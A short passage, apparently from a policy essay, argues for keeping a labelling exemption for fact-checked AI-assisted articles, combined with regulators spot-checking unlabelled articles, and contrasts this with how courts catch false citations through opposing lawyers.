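Courts have an advantage in catching mistakes because the other side wants to find them. Overstock's lawyers gave the judge a table of the false citations with their reply. A charity's website has no such opponent, and a reader who sees no label has little reason to suspect that AI wrote the article, let alone to complain that nobody checked it.

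If the exemption were abolished, a newspaper that had checked every line would have to use the same label as a website that had checked nothing. Readers would learn less from the label, and publishers would have less reason to check. The exemption is worth keeping, but regulators would need to ask for evidence of fact-checking in a sample of unlabelled articles, without waiting for complaints.
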